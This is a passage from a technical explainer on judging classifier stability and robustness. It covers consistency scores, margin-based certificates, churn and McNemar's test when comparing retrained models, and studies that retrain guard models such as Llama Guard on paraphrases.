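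Stability also helped in one other case, detecting attacked images. Kalita and Singh searched for small changes that would make the networks fail, using an attack that was not designed to evade the consistency check. When each pixel could change by at most 2/255 of its range, the consistency score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the attack had made the networks more confident in the wrong class than they usually were in the right one. Measuring how far the network's internal representation moved under the same six perturbations worked better still, with an AUROC of 0.91, though an attacker who knows how the detector works can defeat it.

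The consistency score was less useful for kinds of input the networks had not been trained to classify. When Kalita and Singh mixed photographs of house numbers into the CIFAR-10 images, the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.890 for confidence.

### A no-flip certificate based on the margin

The margin result also explains the certificate described earlier. Kalita and Singh perturb 1,000 unlabelled images to find a threshold, then certify any new prediction whose margin exceeds it. For each image, they multiply the size of the largest change in its raw scores by $\sqrt{2}$. For a 5% setting, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values.

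Suppose a certified prediction for a new image would flip under one of the perturbations. By the margin result, $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in the image's raw scores is then at least its margin, which exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 1,000, this value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 values, so the chance that it lies above the threshold is at most 50 in 1,001, or just under 5%.

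Unlike randomized smoothing, the certificate applies to the original classifier, and it doesn't require the tester to perturb the new image.

The 5% limit applies to the share of *all* images that are both certified and unstable, not to the share of certified images that are unstable. For the frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images, so the guarantee would have held even if all of them had flipped. But over all 84 runs, the rule certified 23% of images on average, and only about 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped.

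Kalita and Singh computed the threshold on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied it to damaged ones, which the guarantee doesn't cover. No certified prediction flipped, but the rule certified fewer than 1% of the damaged images.

As described earlier, certified predictions were more often correct than the rest. The rule selects images by their margin alone, so this is not separate evidence that stability indicates correctness. A developer who only wants to filter out likely errors can use some labelled examples to set a threshold directly on confidence or the margin.

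### Evidence from other researchers

Kalita and Singh's results come from one recent preprint, whose experiments used mostly small images and mild perturbations. Their mathematical result holds for any classifier that picks the class with the highest raw score, but their finding that right and wrong predictions move by similar amounts might not hold on other images or perturbations.

In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) measured how much a network's class probabilities changed when they mirrored, blurred or otherwise altered an image. On STL-10, using the change after mirroring to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.807 for the network's confidence. Using the change after converting the image to grey gave 0.708. No single transformation gave a meaningful improvement over confidence.

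Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a small neural network to recognise a classifier's errors from its raw scores. Giving the network the scores for five transformed copies as well as the clean image raised the network's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.846 on STL-10. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes (0.848 to 0.864), and smaller still on ImageNet (0.866 to 0.875).

This conflicts with Kalita and Singh's finding that stability added almost nothing to a detector on clean images, plausibly because the two detectors received different information. Kalita and Singh's detector received only the share of unchanged outputs and the average change in confidence. Bahat and Shakhnarovich's received the leading raw scores for every copy, so it could learn to average them, which Kalita and Singh also found useful. It also needed labelled examples of the classifier's errors. Perturbed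 copies can therefore help to detect errors, but counting matching outputs discards much of the information they provide.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may want to know a deployed classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs. The agreement score is a poor estimate of this accuracy because a classifier can give the same wrong output when the input is perturbed, as happened with the retinal scans.

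The simplest alternative is average confidence. If a model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. The two often differ when the inputs change, as the overconfidence on noisy images shows.

Average thresholded confidence corrects for some of this. The developer uses labelled clean images to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images, 900 predictions exceed the threshold. The developer then applies the same threshold to the new inputs. If 780 of 1,000 predictions exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

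Kalita and Singh tried this on damaged CIFAR-10 images. The estimates differed from the true accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on average. Replacing confidence with the consistency score raised the error to 12.4 points, which was also worse than the simplest method, average confidence, at 9.1 points.

Stability was also worse than confidence at detecting that the inputs had changed. Kalita and Singh set a detection threshold using some types of damage and tested it on others, then averaged the success rates on damaged and undamaged images. The average was 0.94 for confidence, 0.76 for agreement and 0.72 for the consistency score.

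#### Comparing whole models

Agreement looks more promising for comparing models or test sets than for judging single predictions. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) defines a score called effective invariance. The score is 0 if the model classifies the clean and transformed images differently. Otherwise, it is the square root of the product of the two confidences. If a model predicts "cat" with 90% confidence before a rotation and 70% after, the score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.7}$, or about 0.79.

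They averaged this score over each test set for 150 ImageNet models, using rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and conversion to greyscale. Models with higher scores were generally more accurate, with correlations above 0.8 on every test set, including sketches and heavily blurred photographs. For a single model tested on many kinds of damaged images, the correlation was above 0.9. Under such shifts, the score tracked accuracy more closely than either of the measures it combines, agreement and average confidence.

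These correlations don't contradict Kalita and Singh. A developer can use one to guess which of two models is more accurate, but turning a score into an accuracy estimate requires labelled results from several other test sets. Kalita and Singh also used much milder perturbations. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may not hold for networks whose design makes them insensitive to rotation. Such a network could score highly for rotation whatever its accuracy.

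#### Agreement between two models

Some methods estimate accuracy from agreement between *different* models on the same unlabelled inputs. Kalita and Singh cite several studies in which such agreement predicted accuracy after a distribution shift. That evidence doesn't apply to one model's agreement with itself.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. It will label a husky in the snow as a wolf, and it will give a slightly rotated copy the same label because the snow is still there. A second model that has learned to use the animal's face will disagree, which shows that one of them is wrong. But two models can make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from the same data. For example, if one class was rare in that data, both may fail to recognise it.

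Other methods use the developer's knowledge of the classes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with an estimator that uses the class frequencies in the training data as its reference. Most of the estimator's errors were below 0.1, and it was less sensitive than average confidence to shifts in the predicted labels. It would presumably do worse if the true class frequencies had changed, as they had for the retinal scans.

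Labelling a small random sample often estimates accuracy better than any of these methods. With 100 labelled inputs, the estimate is off by at most about 4 points on average, compared with 4.9 points for thresholded confidence in Kalita and Singh's test. This limit holds however the inputs have changed.

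## Comparing a model before and after retraining

A rise in the agreement score after retraining, say from 90% to 93%, doesn't by itself show that a classifier has become more robust. The score compares the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, and retraining changes both.

### Four outputs for each input

To compare two versions of a model, the tester runs both on every clean input and its perturbed copy, which gives four outputs per input. Each version's agreement score is the share of inputs on which its clean and perturbed outputs match. Churn is the share of clean inputs on which the old and new versions give different outputs. The tester can also measure either version's accuracy on the clean or perturbed inputs, but only this measure needs labels.

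The table shows four things that can happen to a message that a content filter ought to flag.

| Old, clean | Old, perturbed | New, clean | New, perturbed | Agreement score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | passed | flagged | flagged | rises | unchanged |
| flagged | passed | passed | passed | rises | falls |
| passed | passed | flagged | flagged | unchanged | rises |
| passed | passed | flagged | passed | falls | rises |

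In the second row, the old version catches the original message but misses the copy, and the new version misses both. The filter has become worse, but its outputs now match, so the agreement score rises. In the bottom row, the new version catches an original that the old one missed, and the score falls.

Each version is scored against its own clean output, so the reference changes when the developer retrains the model. Using the old version's clean output as a fixed reference would count every corrected error as a failure. If agreement rises after retraining, the tester needs labels to find out why.

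Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled inputs. Versions A and B are two possible results of retraining the same old model.

| | Old version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Right both times | 820 | 850 | 810 |
| Wrong and unchanged | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Clean accuracy | 88% | 89% | 84% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 84% | 86.5% | 83% |

A and B both gained 3 points. A did so by giving the right output on both members of 30 more pairs, whereas B added 40 stable errors and was right on both members of 10 fewer pairs. Without labels, the two versions would look equally successful.

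### Churn and negative flips

In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) illustrate how widely churn can vary, using an old model with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. At best, the new model keeps every correct output and fixes one error per hundred inputs, so the churn is 1%. At worst, the two models make their errors on entirely different inputs, so the new model fixes all of the old one's errors (10% of inputs) but adds its own (9%), and the churn is 19%. In general, churn lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum.

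Churn isn't bad in itself, since a model can't correct an error without changing an output. The harmful changes are negative flips, inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. In this example, anywhere from 0% to 9% of inputs could be negative flips. Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention loan applicants whom a lender would have approved before an update but rejects after it, and the higher average accuracy doesn't help these applicants.

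A developer can partly anticipate churn. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained several models of nearly equal quality and marked the test inputs on which they disagreed. These often included most of the inputs whose output changed after a later update. If the marked inputs include an important group of customers, the developer can check that group first after each update.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

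1. Freeze the test inputs and the random perturbations. Both versions should receive the same saved copies, with the same noise and the same typing errors. Otherwise, some of the difference between the scores will come from the draw. Check too that none of the test inputs have entered the new version's training data.

2. Regenerate any perturbations that come from a search. A search finds the weak points of one particular model, so perturbations that fooled the old version may fail against the new one simply because its weak points are elsewhere. Run the same search, with the same settings and effort, separately against each version.

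3. Hold back some types of perturbation from training. If the developer trains on blur and typing errors, the test should also include changes that the model has never seen. Report the results for the two groups separately.

4. Train several copies with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and changing it alone can change the outputs. When Kalita and Singh retrained ResNet-18 on retinal scans, the gap between its accuracy and its consistency score narrowed by 14.5 percentage points on average, but with a spread of 7.7 points over three seeds. For another network, MobileNetV2, the spread was only 1.2. A single run of ResNet-18 could have been quite misleading.

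5. Use a paired test. Count the inputs that became stable and the inputs that became unstable, instead of comparing only the two totals.

A paired test on 1,000 inputs can show that one new model is more stable than one old model. To claim that the new training method improves stability, the developer has to train models with several random seeds under both the old and new methods and show that the gain recurs.

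### Working through a rise from 90% to 93%

Suppose that the tester has followed this procedure on 1,000 inputs, and 900 outputs were stable before retraining and 930 after. These totals are compatible with very different changes:

| | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable in both versions | 890 | 850 |
| Gained (unstable before, stable now) | 40 | 80 |
| Lost (stable before, unstable now) | 10 | 50 |
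| Unstable in both versions | 60 | 20 |
| McNemar's statistic | 18 | 6.9 |

McNemar's test, used earlier for changes in accuracy, works equally well here. The statistic is:

$$\frac{(\text{gained} - \text{lost})^2}{\text{gained} + \text{lost}}$$

With 40 gained and 10 lost, the statistic is $30^2/50 = 18$. With 80 gained and 50 lost, it is $30^2/130 \approx 6.9$. If retraining had no overall effect on stability, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so neither rise is likely to be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger in the first case, because a value that large would occur by chance about once in 45,000 tests, compared with nearly once in a hundred for the second. The 95% interval for the improvement is 1.6 to 4.4 points in the first case and 0.8 to 5.2 points in the second.

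In the case with many changes, 50 of the 70 inputs that the new version flips on were stable in the old version. If an input's stability in the old version had no bearing on its stability in the new one, we would expect about 93 gains and 63 losses. The 80 gains and 50 losses here are close to that, which suggests that retraining replaced most of the old weak points with new ones. The tester should check whether the lost inputs have something in common, such as a particular class or type of customer.

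This version of the test needs one yes-or-no result per input. If each input has several perturbed copies, the tester can count it as stable only if every copy gets the same output as the original, or resample inputs to get a confidence interval for the difference in agreement between the two models.

This only shows that stability rose. If labels are available, the tester should repeat the calculation for inputs on which the model is right both before and after the perturbation. The same calculation shows how churn weakens evidence about accuracy. If the models with 90% and 91% accuracy differ on only 10 of 1,000 inputs, all of them improvements, the statistic is 10. If they differ on 190, it is 0.5, and the extra point of accuracy could easily be due to chance.

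### Training guard models on paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* goes on from measuring how guard models react to paraphrases to training them to react less. The method needs no human labels:

1. A language model writes paraphrases of a response, and the same model removes those whose meaning has changed.
2. The guard model gives each remaining version a safety score between 0 and 1.
3. The method combines these scores into a single target for the whole set.
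4. Training moves the score of every version towards the target.

The method sets the target according to how the paraphrases' scores are skewed, rather than using their mean. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, it uses the 25th percentile so that these outliers don't raise the target. If a few score as much less safe, it uses the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it uses the 40th.

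| Guard model | Average flip rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

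After retraining, flip rates fell for all six models, and accuracy rose for five. The reported 58% reduction in variability and 2.5% improvement in accuracy are relative changes. In absolute terms, the average flip rate fell by 21 percentage points and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points.

These flip rates also differ from those in earlier sections because a response counts as a flip if *any* of its paraphrases changes the label, so the rate depends on the number of paraphrases. The average gives equal weight to three groups of responses, those the model had rated confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe, regardless of their size. For the larger Llama Guard, the flip rate for confidently safe responses was 0.25% before training, which is possible only with about 400 responses or more. The 83.33% for ambiguous responses could come from 5 flips among only 6 responses. The average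 of 44.5% is therefore far higher than the share of all responses that flipped.

The accuracy figures come from a separate set of labelled responses, so we can't calculate how often the guard models were right on both a response and its paraphrase. This matters because a model with a low flip rate can still be inaccurate. After training, the smaller version of ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate in the table but was still wrong on more than half of the labelled responses, even though the task has only two classes.

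#### What the "N/A" cells mean

The study also compares its target with two simpler ones. These are the averages for the larger models, with accuracy as a relative change:

| Target | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, confidently safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | N/A | 13.8% | 0.00% | −0.7% |
| Median | N/A | 30.6% | 0.03% | −0.6% |
| Adjusted for lopsided scores | 10.2% | 28.7% | 0.08% | +2.75% |

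Training on the mean gave the lowest flip rate, partly because it raised the safety scores so much that some models drifted towards calling everything safe, which is a dangerous fault in a safety filter. The "N/A" entries mark models that no longer rated any response as confidently unsafe, which left no responses to count for the flip rate. Though they may look like missing data, these entries are the most important result in the table.

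Flip rates within confidence groups can change when no output does. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it, so it can't create or remove a flip at a threshold of 0.5. Yet it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate for ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%. For example, if 5 of 10 ambiguous responses flip and scaling moves 150 stable responses into the ambiguous range, the rate falls to 5 in 160, or 3%, with the same outputs. When comparing versions, testers should group inputs by something that retraining can't change, such as the true class or the old version's score.

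#### Paraphrases that change the meaning

If some of the paraphrases change the correct answer, training on them teaches the model to ignore changes that matter. The small language model that wrote the paraphrases also filtered them, but not reliably. On a benchmark of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at its ordinary setting had been rated very similar in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected nearly all the genuine paraphrases.

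One of the study's examples is doubtful. It treats "They should go back to their own country" as a paraphrase of a sentence about people being required to return to their national jurisdictions. Retraining changed Llama Guard's score for the formal version from 0.50 to 0.19, and for the blunt version from 0.02 to 0.06. The model became more consistent, but it now rejects a fairly neutral legal statement with more confidence.

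### Training on the majority answer

Hejabi and colleagues use their formula for pairwise agreement, given earlier, to evaluate a training method called Flip-Flop Consistency. The method asks a language model each question in several wordings and takes the answer that more than half of the wordings produce. It then trains the model to give that answer under every wording. It also moves the model's probabilities for wordings where it is less confident towards those for the wordings where it gave the majority answer most confidently. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question.

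On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, average agreement over 11 datasets rose by 11.6 points, from 66.9% to 78.5%, and average F1 rose by 8.9 points. Since F1 measures correctness, the two gains together are much better evidence than agreement alone. The averages conceal large differences, though:

| Dataset | Task | Agreement before | After | F1 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest ending | 50.9 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 70.3 |
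| RTE | Decide whether one sentence implies another | 85.1 | 93.4 | 77.9 | 81.6 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 74.3 | 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning twice | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

The method reinforces the model's most common answer. If the model outputs "yes" for nine of fifteen wordings, training pushes the other six towards "yes", even when "yes" is wrong. This works on tasks where the majority answer is usually correct. Hejabi and colleagues checked the majority answers against the labels and found them least reliable on WSC, WiC and CB. On WSC and WiC, agreement across wordings rose after training, but F1 fell.

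Hejabi and colleagues warn that high agreement may come from a collapsed model that predicts one label for everything, so they also report F1. A tester without labels can partly check for this by comparing how often each version of the model predicts each class. If the share of "no" answers rises from 70% to 95% after retraining, some of the extra agreement probably comes from collapse.

Agreement can also fall while performance improves. Swarm distillation, an earlier method, trains the model's output for each wording to match its outputs for the others, without a majority vote. On WSC, it lowered agreement from 74.3% to 68.6% but raised F1 from 42.4 to 46.1.

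### Gains that don't carry over

A model trained on a perturbation often becomes stable under that perturbation but few others. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2018 by training image classifiers on distorted photographs. The networks could outperform people on the distortion they had trained on, but training on one kind of noise barely helped with another that looked similar to people. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues tested networks trained with newer methods that had done well on ImageNet-C, the standard collection of damaged images. The networks did significantly worse on types of damage that looked different from those in the collection.

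The more recent studies include tests of this kind, with mixed results. *Guarding the Meaning* rewrote responses in four styles that the guard models had not seen in training, including legal language and pirate talk. Six models with three confidence groups each give 18 flip rates, of which 14 fell and 4 rose. Three of the four increases were among confidently safe responses:

| Flip rate for confidently safe responses, unseen styles | Before | After |
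|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 18.9% | 26.9% |

Some of this may come from responses moving between groups. Even so, the training didn't clearly make these three models more stable on unfamiliar rewordings of ordinary safe text, although it reduced their average flip rate on familiar ones by at least 44%.

For RTE, Hejabi and colleagues trained on five wordings and tested on another five. For three harder datasets of the same type, they trained on five or ten wordings and tested on another five. Agreement and F1 on the unseen wordings generally improved as the number of training wordings grew, although scores on one dataset dipped slightly with ten. This is evidence that the gains carry over to new wordings, but all the wordings came from the same public collection and none contained typing errors or other noise,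 so the method might help less when users write carelessly.

Testers should hold back whole families of perturbations from retraining, because a model trained on one type of random noise will find another type easier to handle than blur or rotation. A gain limited to the trained perturbations can still be valuable if they are the ones that occur in use, but the report should name them and not claim robustness in general.

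### Updates that weaken some inputs

The studies discussed so far measure whether a classifier's output stays the same under ordinary rewording. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) instead measure whether it stays correct under attack. They count an image as withstanding attack if a search finds no small perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. They call it a robustness negative flip when an image withstands attack on the old version but not on the new one. They ran a new search against each version, as the procedure above recommends.

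They took seven published CIFAR-10 networks, all designed to resist attack, and considered every way of replacing one with another. Even when the new network was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of images were robustness negative flips. We can reconstruct the gains and losses on the 2,000 test images from their figures. Two replacements show how much an average can leave out. The networks are numbered from least to most robust.

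| Replacement | Images the attack fooled before | After | Newly resistant | Newly vulnerable | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 3 by network 5 | 41.6% | 40.7% | 144 | 126 | 1.2 |
| Network 1 by network 7 | 44.2% | 36.7% | 214 | 65 | 80 |

The apparent small improvement from replacing network 3 with network 5 could easily be due to chance, with a test statistic of only 1.2, and the replacement made 126 images newly vulnerable. Network 7 is clearly more robust than network 1, though 65 images that were robust under network 1 are vulnerable under network 7.

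Developers can try to avoid such losses by making the new network imitate the old one where the old one was right. Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this on clean images. Angioni and colleagues extended it to attacked images. Their own method, robustness-congruent training, starts from the new network and minimises a sum of three penalties on attacked images:

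$$\gamma \cdot (\text{error on the label}) + \alpha \cdot (\text{distance from the new network}) + \beta \cdot (\text{distance from the old network})$$

The distances are between raw class scores. The last penalty applies only where the old network was right, and the three weights add up to 1. The table shows each method's average change, in percentage points, relative to simply swapping the networks, over the ten replacements that caused the most robustness negative flips. Negative numbers are improvements.

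| Method | Clean error | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| The same on attacked images | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Robustness-congruent training | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Positive-congruent training gives the best results on clean images but weakens the defence against attack. In the worst case, it cut clean error from 12.9% to 5.4% and negative flips from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the share of images on which the attack could fool the network rose from 41% to 84%. Checking only clean accuracy and negative flips would have missed this loss of robustness. Robustness-congruent training avoids the damage, but its benefit is small. It removed about a third of the negative flips on clean images and hardly any of the robustness negative flips.

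### When accuracy rises and stability falls

The retinal scans from OCTMNIST show the opposite pattern. Kalita and Singh first trained only the final layer of each network, which left many stable errors. They then retrained every layer of two of the networks and also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the scans alone.

| Network | Accuracy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, final layer only | 62.9% | 91.3% |
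| ResNet-18, all layers retrained | 74.2% | 87.7% |
| MobileNetV2, final layer only | 65.1% | 91.8% |
| MobileNetV2, all layers retrained | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 75.3% | 95.3% |

Retraining all the layers raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 11.3 points but lowered its agreement score by 3.6. Someone who monitored agreement alone would have rejected the better classifier. Agreement probably fell partly because the network had begun to recognise drusen, a rare class for which its recall rose from 12% to 33%. When a network rarely predicts a class, perturbing the input can't often switch its output between that class and another.

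We can use the published figures to check whether the extra flips cancelled out the gain. After retraining, ResNet-18 was right on 74.2% of clean scans and its output flipped in 12.3% of comparisons. It was therefore right both times in at least 61.9% of comparisons, even if every flip turned a right output into a wrong one. Before retraining, it was right both times in at most 62.9%, its clean accuracy. The retrained version is thus at worst 1 point behind, and almost certainly ahead, since some flips must have started from wrong outputs. For MobileNetV2, the same calculation gives at least 55.2% after retraining and at most 65.1% before. These bounds are too far apart to settle the question without the labelled pairs.

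Lower stability wasn't an unavoidable cost of higher accuracy. The ResNet-18 trained from scratch did better than the retrained one on both measures.

### Questions to ask about a 17-point gain

In *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024) report that their method increased robustness by 17 percentage points on average. The work is a student project at the Technical University of Munich, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished benchmark. But companies and researchers make similar claims, and this one is good practice for reading them.

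The first thing to find out is what the percentage measures. Here it is the success rate on metamorphic tests, which is essentially an agreement score. Mostafa and colleagues point out themselves that a model with one output for everything would score 100%, and they report accuracy alongside it. Their method repeatedly tests a classifier, finds the perturbations it fails on and adds them to the training data. They compare this with the same training algorithms using their standard perturbations:

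| Average of four algorithms | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, new method | Robustness, standard | Robustness, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.5% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12% | 11% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Robustness rose by 9 points on one dataset and not at all on the other, while accuracy fell on both. Neither result matches the 17-point average, so it is unclear which runs that average includes.

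The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look because they are top-five accuracies, which count an output as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. Random guessing would achieve 50% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. One of the standard algorithms got 6% on CIFAR-100, so it had learned almost nothing, yet its robustness was 100%.

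The size of the test set matters just as much. These experiments used 0.1% of each dataset and set aside a fifth of that for testing. Taken literally, this means 60 images from CIFAR-10, with 12 for testing and 6 with labels for training. Some of the published accuracies, such as 70%, are impossible for a single run on 12 images, so the actual number of test images is unclear. If it was 12, a single image changes accuracy by about 8 percentage points, roughly twice the difference between the methods on CIFAR-10.

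The method draws its training perturbations from the same pool as its tests, so we can't tell from the scores whether the gains extend to perturbations outside that pool. Both methods also started from untrained networks, so the scores compare two ways of training rather than one model before and after retraining.

### What the figures justify

The conclusion depends on how agreement and correctness change together.

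| Pattern after retraining | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model is right both times on more inputs, by more than chance and across seeds. Clean accuracy and recall for each class hold up, and the gain extends to held-back perturbations. | More robust to perturbations of these kinds |
| The same, but only on the perturbations used in training. | More robust to those perturbations, undecided for others |
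| Agreement rises by more than chance, but the model is not right both times on more inputs. | Only more stable |
| Agreement rises by more than chance, and there are no labels. | Only more stable, until someone checks a labelled sample |
| Agreement rises, but the model predicts one class much more often or ignores changes that should alter its output. | Only more stable, and possibly worse |
| The gains and losses are within chance, or the seeds disagree. | Undecided |
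| Accuracy and agreement move in opposite directions. | Undecided, until the tester counts the inputs that are right both times |

By this standard, Version A in the invented example is more robust if its gain also appears on held-back perturbations and across seeds, while Version B is only more stable. Flip-Flop Consistency made Qwen more robust to the tested wordings on HellaSwag but only more stable on WiC. It is undecided whether network 5 is more robust than network 3, which it replaced.

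A retrained model can be more robust on average even though some inputs became unstable or wrong. A developer who claims that the model is "more robust" should also publish the number of these inputs, and decide before release how many are acceptable. Fifty in 1,000 may not matter for a photo-tagging service, but a person should review each one if the system helps doctors choose treatments.
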